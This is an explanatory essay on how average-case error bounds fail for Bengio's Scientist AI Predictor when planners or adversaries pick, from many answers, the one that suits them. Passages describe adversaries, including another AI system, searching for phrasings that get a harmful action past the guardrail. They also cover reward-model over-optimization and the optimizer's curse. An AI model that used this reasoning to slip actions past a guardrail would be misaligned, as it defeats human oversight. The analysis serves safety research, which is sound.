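# Average-case error bounds and questions chosen by an optimizing user

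## A predictor trained towards one correct answer, and who asks it questions

An average-case error bound limits how wrong a predictive model is likely to be when its questions come at random from a stated source. The standard bounds in machine-learning theory cover new questions from the same source as the training questions. People who use the finished model bring their own questions, and they often compare the answers to many questions and act on whichever answer suits them best. That kind of search tends to find questions where the model is wrong, even if such questions are rare.

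The problem bears directly on an AI safety proposal called the Scientist AI. Its leading advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to the big companies' models. The core of the design is a network that only returns probabilities. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The argument for this claim rests partly on probability theory.

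### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Suppose a gardener has two theories about wet grass. The simple theory is that only dew wets the grass, which happens after one dry night in ten. The longer theory is that a neighbour also has a sprinkler on an erratic timer, so the grass is wet after half of all dry nights. Before checking the lawn, the gardener gives the simple theory a probability of 80% and the sprinkler theory 20%. These starting weights are the prior. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests giving a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down a prior weight proportional to 2^(−L). If the sprinkler theory is two bits longer, it gets a quarter of the simple theory's weight, which produces the 80% and 20% split.

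Two dry nights follow, and the grass is wet both mornings. The chance of that was 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.01 under the simple theory and 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 under the sprinkler theory. Multiplying each figure by its theory's prior gives 0.008 and 0.05, and rescaling these to add up to one gives posterior probabilities of about 14% and 86%.

The gardener probably cares more about tomorrow's grass than about theories. The posterior predictive is the average of the theories' forecasts, weighted by the posterior, which gives 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.5, or about 0.44. A gardener who just picked the best-fitting theory would have said 0.50. The gap is small here, but it can be large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which implies that some action is harmful. A model that picks the wrong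 explanation will approve the action, while one that averages over both will report a substantial chance of harm.

A query is a pair of statements (x, y), and its answer is the probability of y given the context x. In the gardener's query, x is "no rain tonight" and y is "the grass is wet tomorrow morning". Once the prior and the data are fixed, probability theory assigns one number to every query whose context is possible. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the exact answers after n observations the posterior target, written P_n, and the network that approximates them the Predictor, written Q.

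P_n can be wrong about the world. If the neighbour moved out yesterday, 0.44 is a bad forecast, even though it is the right answer given what the gardener had seen. From here on, an accurate Predictor means one whose answers are close to P_n.

### One network for every query

An example with two theories and one lawn can be worked out by hand. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass in the 2025 paper to show how quickly this stops being possible. It may be easy to say how likely wet grass is if it rained. Working out how likely it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet, involves every other way for grass to get wet, such as sleet or sprinklers, in every combination. Each yes-or-no fact that the query leaves open doubles the number of cases. Thirty such facts make about a billion cases, and a question about a drug or an election leaves far more than thirty open. The calculation must also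 sum over theories, which can be of any length. Exact inference is intractable in the sense that nobody has the computing power to finish the sum.

Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates the sum separately for each query by stepping at random through the possible cases and tallying the ones it visits. It can be slow, and it can get stuck around one cluster of explanations and miss another. With amortized inference, developers instead train a single neural network in advance on a huge number of queries, and each answer then takes one quick pass through the network. Most later queries were not in the training data, so their answers depend on how well the network generalizes.

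A network can be trained towards answers that nobody can calculate. For a single theory, developers can often compute or at least approximate the prior times the likelihood. To get the theory's probability, they would have to divide that product by its total over all theories, which is hard to compute. Some training objectives don't need the total, including those for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are models that learn to produce objects in proportion to a given score. The loss reaches zero only when the network produces theories in exactly the right proportions. Developers can then use theories from the model to generate as many artificial examples as their computing power allows, so the supply of real data doesn't limit how closely the network can match its target.

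It still matters which queries the developers train on. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the training loss is an average over queries drawn from a distribution π, the training-query distribution. A bad answer therefore adds a lot to the loss if the query is common under π, and almost nothing if it is very rare. Once the Predictor is in use, queries follow the deployment-query distribution, λ, which may differ from π. For example, a network trained mostly on summer lawns may be asked many questions about January. The next section gives inequalities for how far the network's average error under π limits its error under λ.

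Even for familiar questions, the predictor's training will be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping mountains with very poor eyesight and an altimeter that measures only the height of the spot where the mapper stands. The mapper can miss a whole mountain, or find it but misplace the summit. They call the remaining uncertainty "computational uncertainty" because more computing would reduce it and it doesn't come from a lack of data.

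### The Scientist AI in outline

The February 2025 paper is a research plan with no equations. Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a world model, which generates causal theories and weighs them by their posterior, and an "inference machine", the amortized network that answers queries. The inference machine keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. They want scientists to use the system for research, including choosing experiments, and they also want it to serve as a guardrail around other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded some threshold. They would first fine-tune an existing language model as a stopgap guardrail, and later train the whole system from scratch.

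By July 2026 there was a formal paper on the Predictor, with definitions and a theorem. In it, an "Explainer" takes over part of the earlier job of generating theories. It proposes statements that might bear on a query, much as a mathematician might sketch the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over them to improve its answer.

The 2026 design also specifies how to handle data in much more detail. A preprocessing step turns nearly all text into records of the form "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", and states only measurements, program outputs and proofs as plain facts. The Predictor then has to explain why somebody wrote the sentence, and it assigns a probability to whether the Earth is flat, as it does for other hidden facts.

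The Scaffold is ordinary code that surrounds the Predictor and that people can audit. It sends queries to the Predictor and determines which answers reach the user. Before releasing an answer, it runs the guardrail, which compares the predicted odds of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the odds if it gives no answer. If releasing the answer raises the odds too much, the Scaffold withholds it.

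In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user might turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. But in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described building an agent out of the Predictor as the next step after the guardrail, and said that much the same mathematics would keep it safe. The choice of queries matters more under this plan, because such an agent picks its actions by comparing the Predictor's answers.

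### The uniqueness argument

A chatbot can reply to a message in many acceptable ways, and training that rewards approval may favour the replies that steer people. The 2025 plan is meant to remove that freedom. According to Bengio and colleagues, the prior and the data fix one correct probability for each query, and the training objective has a single global optimum, at which the network returns exactly those probabilities and "the only possible output is the uniquely correct answer". They argue that having a goal requires being able to make an arbitrary choice, to prefer one outcome when one could equally have preferred its opposite. A network at the optimum has no such choice, and it cannot alter a forecast to bring about some result, because any other probability would raise the loss.

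They also claim that more computing power brings the network closer to the optimum, so a bigger Scientist AI should be safer. They contrast this with today's language models, in which they see deceptive behaviour increasing with more training.

They also list exceptions. The probability of y given x is a ratio that becomes zero over zero if x is impossible, so any answer satisfies the objective. They would have the guardrail reject queries whose premise is impossible or very improbable. Forecasts that affect their own outcome are another exception. If publishing a forecast that a candidate will win helps the candidate win, several different forecasts could each come true once published. The 2025 remedy is to ask for the probability in an imagined world where nobody sees the answer. In the 2026 version, the Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an event with consequences, and where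 several forecasts would be self-consistent, the Scaffold picks one by written criteria.

Bengio and colleagues point out the biggest gap themselves. Directly after the uniqueness claim, they concede that in practice "the learned neural network will not be a global optimum". Their research plan includes handling the resulting errors with confidence intervals around the answers, stricter thresholds where those intervals are wide, and extra computation at run time.

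This concession matters more than its placement suggests, because uniqueness is a property of P_n, and anyone using the system will actually run Q. Many different networks share any given loss above zero. One might be slightly wrong on every query, while another might be nearly perfect on most queries and badly wrong on a handful that are seldom drawn from π. These errors need not serve a goal, and most of them may well be noise. But training does leave the network some freedom, so the question is how much it has and on which queries. The 2026 paper addresses this with a theorem about how seldom training should produce a dangerous imperfect Predictor.

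### Three kinds of asker

How much those errors matter depends on who is asking. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks the Predictor whether pairs of drugs interact. She takes her queries from the prescriptions on her desk and does not choose them for their answers. If the developers trained on queries like hers, λ is close to π, and the Predictor's error rate on her queries over a year will be roughly what they measured. Some of her queries will get bad answers, but the way she chooses queries does not favour those.

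Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours how a planner could be built from the Predictor. For each candidate action, the planner would query the Predictor for the probability that the action achieves the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and it would choose actions based on the answers. Suppose it evaluates ten thousand actions and takes the one with the highest probability. The query that determines the action is therefore selected for its high answer, so an action that the Predictor overrates is more likely to be chosen than an equally good action that it rates correctly, even if nobody intends any harm.

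The planner need not look like an agent. For research, Bengio and colleagues propose a network that estimates how informative each possible experiment would be, and a generator that proposes experiments with higher estimates more often. This is also selection by predicted value, though a softer kind. In a closely related setting, they warn that planning against an overconfident world model turns up "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose averaging over theories, which addresses overconfidence from relying on a single theory but does not change the distance between Q and P_n.

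Some questions come from an adversary, who wants a wrong answer. Guardrails attract adversaries, because anyone who wants to get a harmful action approved needs to find only one version of it that the Predictor scores as safe. The adversary could be a person trying out phrasings or another AI system that has learned from past rejections. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and there will always be some way around it.

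Bengio's answer is to avoid having such an opponent. The developers would train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and keep the agent from optimizing hard wherever the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. The system would also refuse queries on which its own error estimate is large. Bengio said that the formal guarantees do not depend on that estimate. To work as a practical defence, though, the estimate has to stay accurate on exactly the queries that a search turns up, which is a demanding requirement for another learned quantity. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves adversarial queries outside its scope.

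The planner wants the answer to be right and the adversary wants it to be wrong, but both are selecting users, meaning that they compare the Predictor's answers to many queries before choosing the one they act on. The pharmacist's λ is set before anyone looks at Q, whereas the query a selecting user acts on depends on Q, including its errors. If the developers retrain the network, its errors move to other queries, and the user's search can find them there. A claim that the Predictor is accurate therefore needs to specify which queries it covers.

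## What an average-case error bound says about a single question

The usual way to specify the queries is to name a distribution and average over it. Write e(q) for the Predictor's error on a query q, meaning the distance between its answer Q(y | x) and the exact posterior answer P_n(y | x). Both answers are probabilities, so the error lies between 0 and 1. The expected error under the training-query distribution π weights each query's error by how likely the developers are to draw that query:

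E_π[e] = Σ π(q) e(q)

Under an average-case bound, this sum is at most ε. The examples below use ε = 10^(−6), or one in a million, which would be an excellent result for a network that answers questions about drugs and elections.

Developers minimize a loss, which need not equal the error, so a bound on the average loss must be converted into a bound on the average error. Bengio and colleagues do not specify the form of the loss on each query. If it is the squared error, an average loss of 10^(−6) guarantees only that the average error is at most 10^(−3), since an average can be as large as the square root of the average square. From here on, ε is an upper bound on the average error, not the average loss.

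### From the average to one query

Let w be the total weight of the queries with an error above 0.1. These queries add at least 0.1 × w to the average error, and the other queries can't lower it because errors are never negative. So 0.1 × w is at most 10^(−6), and w is at most 10^(−5), or one query in 100,000 by weight. This argument is Markov's inequality.

That should satisfy the hospital pharmacist, as long as her queries resemble draws from π. If she asks 50 a day, it will take more than five years, on average, before she gets an answer that is off by more than 0.1.

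If there are 10^12 equally likely queries, one in 100,000 of them is still 10 million queries. A Predictor that is off by 0.1 on 10 million queries and perfect on the rest has an average error of 10^(−6). A Predictor has the same average error if it gives a probability of 0 on a million queries where the right answer is 1 and is perfect on the rest.

For one particular query, the only limit comes from its own term in the sum. That term, π(q) × e(q), cannot exceed the whole average, so

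e(q) ≤ ε / π(q)

With 10^12 equally likely queries, the bound on each query's error is a million, which is useless because the error never exceeds 1. To get a guaranteed error of at most 0.1, a query needs a weight of at least 10^(−5). The weights add up to one, so at most 100,000 queries can have that much, however the developers choose π. At least 999,999,900,000 queries have no such guarantee.

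The figure of one in 100,000 therefore applies to a query drawn at random from π. Someone who knows only that a query came from π can reasonably give it that chance of a large error, but may need a very different number after learning more about the query, such as its topic or the answer it got.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident falsehoods, such as an answer below 0.1 when the exact posterior is above 0.2. Any such answer has an error above 0.1, so Markov's inequality limits how common they are. But they call their guarantee "distributional" and accept that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

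An average-case error bound can also justify a safety margin, but the margin may fail more often among the actions a guardrail approves. Suppose the guardrail should block any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, and the Predictor's error is nearly always below 0.01. The guardrail could then approve only actions that the Predictor scores below 4%. With ε = 10^(−6), the queries that break this margin have a total weight of at most one in 10,000. But if the guardrail approves only one proposal in a hundred, and all the bad queries are among the approvals, then as many as one approval in a hundred is a mistake, which is a hundred times the rate among all proposals.

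### When the questions change

Suppose the pharmacist moves to a children's hospital. Questions about children made up 1% of training queries but make up half of hers, and the mix of questions within each age group stays the same. Each question about a child is then 50 times as likely under her distribution, λ, as under the training distribution, π, and each question about an adult is about half as likely. These factors are the density ratios λ(q)/π(q).

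Her expected error follows from multiplying and dividing by π:

E_λ[e] = Σ λ(q) e(q) = Σ [λ(q)/π(q)] π(q) e(q) ≤ R × E_π[e]

R is the largest density ratio. In her case R is 50, so her expected error is at most 0.00005. Her expected error would equal that bound if all the Predictor's errors concerned children. The inequality's main advantage is that people can use it without knowing where the errors are.

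The bound is useless once R reaches 1/ε, here a million, and a single unusual query can make R that large. If one in a million of her questions concerns a new drug that had a weight of 10^(−14) in training, the ratio for that drug is 10^8 and the bound on her expected error becomes 100, even though the drug can hardly affect her average error.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved a family of inequalities that includes this one and some that are less sensitive to outliers in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012). They wanted to combine models trained on, for example, movie and book reviews into one that works on travel reviews. They measured the difference between two distributions using the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At infinite order, the divergence depends on the largest density ratio. At order 2, it depends on the average ratio over the user's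 queries, which equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence Σ (λ(q) − π(q))²/π(q).

To get the chi-square version, write each term λ(q)e(q) as the product of λ(q)/√π(q) and √π(q) e(q), and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_λ[e] ≤ √((1 + χ²) × E_π[e²]) ≤ √((1 + χ²) × ε)

The last step works because an error between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square. At the children's hospital, the average ratio is about 25 without the new drug and about 125 with it. With the drug, the chi-square bound is 0.011, whereas the bound from the largest ratio was 100. Without the drug, the chi-square bound is 0.005, a hundred times worse than the simpler bound, because of the square root. The chi-square bound becomes useless when the average ratio reaches 1/ε.

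Another way to handle outliers is to assume the model gets them wrong. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) study models that may decline to answer, and measure how much of the test distribution exceeds k times the training distribution. This excess is D_k. If the user counts the whole excess as completely wrong, the remainder has a density ratio of at most k, so the expected error is at most kε + D_k. With k = 50, the new drug adds only its own probability, one in a million, to the pharmacist's bound.

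The table compares the three bounds, and any entry of 1 or more is useless.

| Bound on expected error under λ | Children's hospital | With the new drug | A single query of weight 10^(−12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio times ε | 0.00005 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of (average ratio times ε) | 0.005 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 50ε + D_50 | 0.00005 | 0.000051 | just over 1 |

All three fail in the last column. When λ puts all its weight on one query, the largest ratio and the average ratio are both 1/π(q), and the top row reduces to the single-query limit ε/π(q).

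Mansour and colleagues also proved that their bound is nearly tight, so better mathematics cannot improve it much in the general case. In their construction, each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so with ε = 10^(−6) the wrong answers have a combined weight of one in a million. Suppose λ makes each wrongly answered query a thousand times more likely and every other query very slightly less likely. The average density ratio is only about 2, and the two streams of queries differ in roughly one query per thousand. But the expected error rises from 10^(−6) to 10^(−3), close to the chi-square limit of 0.0014. Building such a λ requires locating the errors, which a user can do unintentionally by picking the most attractive of many answers.

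### Queries that training never draws

If π gives a query no weight and λ gives it some, the density ratio is infinite. Kalai and Kanade call such queries "blind spots". Their example is a model trained before 2019 to read lung scans. It had no COVID-19 scans to learn from, however high its average accuracy on the scans it did have.

Developers can avoid weights of exactly zero. The bounds in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) require that every input possible under the target distribution also be possible under the estimated training distributions. The paper's experiments meet this condition with a language model based on pairs of adjacent words and, for images, a density estimate that spreads probability smoothly around each example. A developer who generates queries artificially could similarly give every permitted query a nonzero probability.

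Zero weights also matter for the uniqueness argument. Because the training loss is an average over π, a query with zero weight adds nothing to it, whatever the Predictor answers. Two networks can therefore both have zero loss and give opposite answers to that query. But Bengio and colleagues also require the loss to reach zero only if the Predictor matches P_n on every query in the family. If each term in the average depends on the answer to only one query, an average over π can meet this requirement only when π gives every query positive weight.

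This problem has a partial solution, because the loss on one query can involve the answers to others. For example, suppose a training term penalizes the Predictor unless its probabilities for "it will rain" and "it will not rain" add up to one. Once the first answer is right, this term determines the second, even if the developers never ask the second question directly. The 2026 design relies on this kind of consistency between statements. But the developers still have to sample the term that connects the two answers, so rare queries with only rare connections to the rest remain nearly unconstrained.

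Positive weight is also a weak condition. If a query has a weight of 10^(−30), its answer must be exactly right when the loss is exactly zero, but it could be anything when the average error is 10^(−6). So weights large enough to make the optimum unique may be far too small to usefully constrain the answers of a network near the optimum.

### Too few examples and too little computation

Uniform convergence applies to every network, but it concerns average errors, so it does not supply the missing guarantee for every query. Wang and Wang (2022) set out the standard terms in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*. The empirical error is the average over the training sample, the generalization error is the expected value under the true distribution, and the gap between them measures overfitting. Uniform convergence means that this gap is small for all the networks under consideration.

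Suppose a network has a million adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, and so 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and its loss lies between 0 and 1. If the developers train it on 10^12 independent queries from π, they can apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. With probability above 99%, the average loss on the training queries is within about 0.0024 of the average loss over π for all those settings simultaneously. This is a strong guarantee because it covers whichever setting the training finds. But it only compares averages, and a setting that gives a million terrible answers out of 10^12 can still have a very low average loss.

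The theorem does address error from too few training examples. A network can fit its examples closely and still go wrong elsewhere, and this can't be detected from a small sample. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues compare the Scientist AI to a program that learns the board game Go. The rules fit on a page of code and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can compute perfect play. A program that imitates human games eventually runs out of them, while one that plays against itself can generate new games for as long as the computers run. The Scientist AI has a similar advantage because it can train on new artificial examples and never has to reuse a small sample, so the gap between the training average and the average over π shrinks towards zero.

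A shortage of observations about the world is a separate problem, which makes P_n itself uncertain or wrong. Synthetic examples can't help, because the system generates them from what it has already learned. For example, simulating a million nights of dew and sprinklers won't tell the gardener whether the neighbour has moved.

Error from too little computation also remains. The network may be too small to represent P_n, or its training may stop early or settle on a poor solution. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so even a program with an endless supply of games will encounter almost none of them. Bengio and colleagues write that their setup turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into "an optimization question" of how to minimize the loss. This is accurate for the target, since the network is trained toward the same P_n that they later use to judge it.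 But the loss is an average over π, so the single-query limit still applies to any imperfect solution.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show how far apart average and worst-case accuracy can be. They trained a network with one input and one output to reproduce a wavy curve from 1,000 evenly spread random samples. The average error was 0.0028, but the worst error was 0.19, about 70 times as large. It occurred in a small region that would be easy to miss on a plot of the whole curve.

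They then proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose the function to learn is itself a neural network of known size, built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The learner may choose each sample point after seeing all the earlier results, and every sample is exact. The number of samples needed to guarantee a small error on average grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, but the number needed to guarantee a small error everywhere, for every such function, grows exponentially. With 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients of at most 2, guaranteeing an accuracy of about a thousandth everywhere takes more than 10^160 samples by their formula.

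When data is unlimited in principle, only computation limits how many examples the developers can produce. Even so, worst-case accuracy may require far more examples than they have the computation to produce.

The theorem doesn't prove that the Predictor has bad answers, because it concerns guarantees that must hold for every function in a large class. Berner and colleagues point out that extra knowledge about the function can make the problem easy. For instance, m exact samples are enough to determine any polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. P_n has plenty of structure, since its answers must obey the laws of probability and paraphrases should get the same answer. A network that learns these regularities will probably do better on rare queries than the inequalities guarantee. But the learner in the theorem gets exact values, while the Scientist AI's developers can't compute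 P_n for most queries. Nobody has yet shown that the structure of P_n is enough to guarantee accurate answers to individual queries.

### More computation, one query at a time

The accuracy claims for the Scientist AI concern what happens as computation grows. Bengio and colleagues define approaching P_n as pointwise convergence, meaning that for each query in the family, the error shrinks to zero as training continues. This doesn't guarantee that the error on the worst query ever falls below a given level, such as 0.1. Each query's error eventually stays below 0.1, but the point at which this happens can come later and later as one goes down the list of queries.

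A Predictor's average error can fall to zero even though, at every step, some query has the largest possible error. For example, if there are infinitely many queries, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a Predictor could be perfect after t steps of training on every query except number t + 1, where its error is 1. It would answer query 500 incorrectly after step 499 and correctly from then on. Every query is eventually answered correctly for good, and the average error under π falls to zero because the weights far down the list must shrink toward zero. Uniform convergence over queries would rule out such a Predictor, since it requires a single step after which all the errors are small.

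The 2026 paper calls its family of queries countable, but the family is actually finite because the paper limits the length of queries in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of L, there are V + V² + … + V^L possible strings, only slightly more than V^L. Each query's error eventually becomes small and stays small, and since there are finitely many queries, there is a point after which all the errors are small. So the worst error also goes to zero in the limit.

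The average error must be extremely close to zero before it guarantees a small error on every query. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and queries of up to 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, the number of possible strings, V^L, is about 10^500. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations make sense at each step, 10^100 queries remain. If these queries have equal weights, the developers would need an average error of 10^(−101) to guarantee, from the average alone, an error of at most 0.1 on each. If the weights are unequal, the same guarantee for the least likely queries requires an even smaller average error.

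Random testing can't come close to establishing such a figure. After a million random test queries with no large errors, a tester can be 95% confident only that large errors have a total weight below about three in a million, and that assumes the tester can tell which answers are wrong. Theory doesn't currently establish the figure either, since Bengio and colleagues give no rate of convergence and leave the effects of finite computation to future work.

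They also assume accuracy in use rather than deriving it from the training loss. Their assumption is that the weight the deployment-query distribution λ puts on queries with more than a small error goes to zero as training continues. This is reasonable for someone like the pharmacist, and a bounded density ratio would justify it if the average error under π goes to zero. But λ stays fixed while the Predictor trains, so the assumption does not cover a selecting user, whose queries depend on the network's answers.

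## How picking the best-looking answer selects for error

Even if the Predictor overrates actions no more often than it underrates them, its answer for the action the planner picks out of ten thousand will be too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in *Management Science* in 2006.

### The optimizer's curse

In Smith and Winkler's model, a decision maker chooses among n options. Option i has a true value μ_i, the expected value that analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The decision maker has only an estimate V_i, perhaps from a $50,000 consulting study. Each estimate is unbiased, so V_i would average μ_i if the analysts could repeat the study many times. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate.

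Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this option disappoints on average. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because μ_b is the highest true value, and the second because V_c is the highest estimate. The identity of b doesn't depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so the average disappointment is at least zero, and it is above zero if another option's estimate has any chance of exceeding b's. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow a bell curve.

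To see how large the effect can be, suppose all the options have the same true value and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment is then the expected value of the largest of n errors:

n ∫ x F(x)^(n−1) f(x) dx

Here f is the bell curve and F(x) is the probability of an error below x. The result is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 3.85 for the planner's ten thousand actions. If every action really has a 70% chance of success and the Predictor's errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the planner will choose an action with a predicted chance of success of about 78%.

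Equal true values are the worst case, because error alone then decides the choice. Smith and Winkler worked out a case with three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart. The curse weakens as Δ grows, but more slowly than they first reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when Δ is one standard deviation of the errors, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when Δ is two. In the latter case, the decision maker picks the truly best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value on average.

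Picking the best-looking option leads to less overestimation when the options share their errors. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, so there is no overestimate on average. Choosing among ten thousand actions that differ only in wording may therefore be like choosing among just a few, as long as the Predictor gives paraphrases the same answer. If it doesn't, each rewording adds another chance of picking an overestimate.

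The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is true when all the estimates are equally noisy, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. That option may not be the best bet when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a number of coins. One label, 50, is exact. The other nine can be off by as much as 19 and range from 36 to 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the exactly labeled box holds.

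The planner could make the same mistake, because the Predictor's answers are probably noisier for actions that are rare under π. If the planner always picks the action with the highest answer, it would then favour rare actions, including some that are worse than common ones.

### Picking from n random queries

The normal example assumes a particular pattern of errors, but a cruder limit holds for any pattern. Suppose a user draws n queries from π, reads all the answers and acts on one of them. The user can only act on query q if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × π(q). Selection can therefore make any query at most n times as likely as it was under π, whatever rule the user follows and wherever the errors are. The density ratio is thus at most n, so the expected error on the chosen query is at most nε.

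The same argument applies to the rate of bad queries. With an average error of 10^(−6), at most one query in 100,000 by weight has an error above 0.1. A user who picks from 100 draws has at most a 10^(−3) chance of acting on such a query. If the planner's ten thousand actions are draws from π, the bound is one in ten. At 100,000 draws it reaches 1 and is useless. If bad queries are as common as the average allows and their answers always look best, a user with 100,000 draws will act on one about 63% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one draw is bad.

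| Queries compared | Expected overestimate with equal options and normal errors, in standard deviations | Limit on the chance of acting on a bad query |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1 |

The overestimate grows slowly because large values are extremely rare among normally distributed errors. The limit in the last column grows in proportion to n because it allows for the worst case, where every badly answered query looks better than every well answered one.

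Operations researchers face the same problem when they choose the decision with the lowest average cost in past data. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) compares two kinds of guarantee for cost forecasts. A pointwise guarantee makes an underestimate unlikely for any single decision fixed in advance, while a uniform guarantee makes it unlikely that the forecast underestimates the cost of even one available decision. Only the uniform guarantee limits the optimizer's curse, because the decision maker may pick the very decision whose cost is underestimated. The equivalent for the Predictor would be a worst-case bound over every query the user might compare.

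A directed search has no n to put into the limit. If a program repeatedly edits a query and keeps the edits that raise the answer, its queries are no longer draws from π after the first step. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran this kind of search for 1,000 steps against a reward model, a network that scores text. Their comparison language model would write the best sequence from that search about once in 10^582 attempts, so a user relying on random draws would practically never see it.

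### Why the exact posterior is immune

The curse disappears if the user compares exact posterior means. Let D be all the data, and let m_i be the posterior mean of option i, so that m_i = E[μ_i | D]. The user picks the option c with the highest posterior mean. Since D determines every m_i, it also determines c. Given D, then, c is just one particular option, and its expected true value is its posterior mean:

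E[μ_c | D] = m_c

By the law of iterated expectations, the average of the conditional averages is the overall average, so averaging both sides over the possible datasets gives E[μ_c] = E[m_c]. The chosen option may still turn out better or worse than its posterior mean, but the differences average to zero however many options the user compared.

Probabilities are a special case. If μ_i is 1 when action i would succeed and 0 when it would fail, its posterior mean is the posterior probability of success. Someone who searched a million queries using P_n and acted on one with an answer of 0.93 would succeed 93% of the time, on average over the worlds that the prior and the data allow.

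This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the two results use different kinds of unbiasedness. Smith and Winkler's estimates are right on average given the true values, while posterior means are right on average given the estimates, which the decision maker has when choosing. If the true values and the errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is half the estimate. The highest of three estimates then averages 1.20, while its posterior mean and the true value of the chosen option both average 0.60.

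Smith and Winkler recommend this correction, and it can also change which option ranks first. Someone who knows that most boxes hold between 40 and 50 coins should heavily discount the noisy label of 60 but not the exact label of 50. The box with the exact label then has the higher estimate.

According to *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't matter whether someone chose the question before or after looking at the data. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) calls this a "selection paradox" because standard statistical methods do require a correction for selection.

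### How the curse comes back

This result is good news for the Scientist AI, because P_n is exactly the kind of answer that a user can safely maximize. But the user queries Q. For the chosen query c, the disappointment splits into two parts:

Q(c) − outcome = [Q(c) − P_n(c)] + [P_n(c) − outcome]

The second bracket averages to zero, because the user chooses c by looking at Q, and Q depends only on the data and on chance in training. The expected disappointment is therefore the average gap between Q and P_n on the queries the user chooses. If Q's errors average to zero over repeated training runs, the optimizer's curse applies to Q in full, with P_n as the true value.

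The *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes the same situation for an agent that maximizes an approximate posterior. Treating Q as a noisy estimate of P_n and applying Bayes' rule again would have the same problem, because the correction would also be approximate and the user would be maximizing the corrected answers. The group expects little benefit from more corrections of this kind, since an agent that could improve its estimate this way should have done so to begin with.

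Calibration would help more. Suppose that when Q answers 0.9 to queries drawn from π, the exact answers average 0.9, and likewise for every other number. A user who takes the highest of n independent draws would then not be disappointed on average, because selecting on Q's answers reveals nothing about a query beyond Q's answer to it. Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), argues that calibration does much to prevent predictable disappointment but gives little assurance about extreme values that seldom come up. This matters here because the user is looking for extreme answers. If Q gives answers above 0.99 to only one query in 100,000, every one of those answers could be 0.1 too high while the average error stays at 10^(−6).

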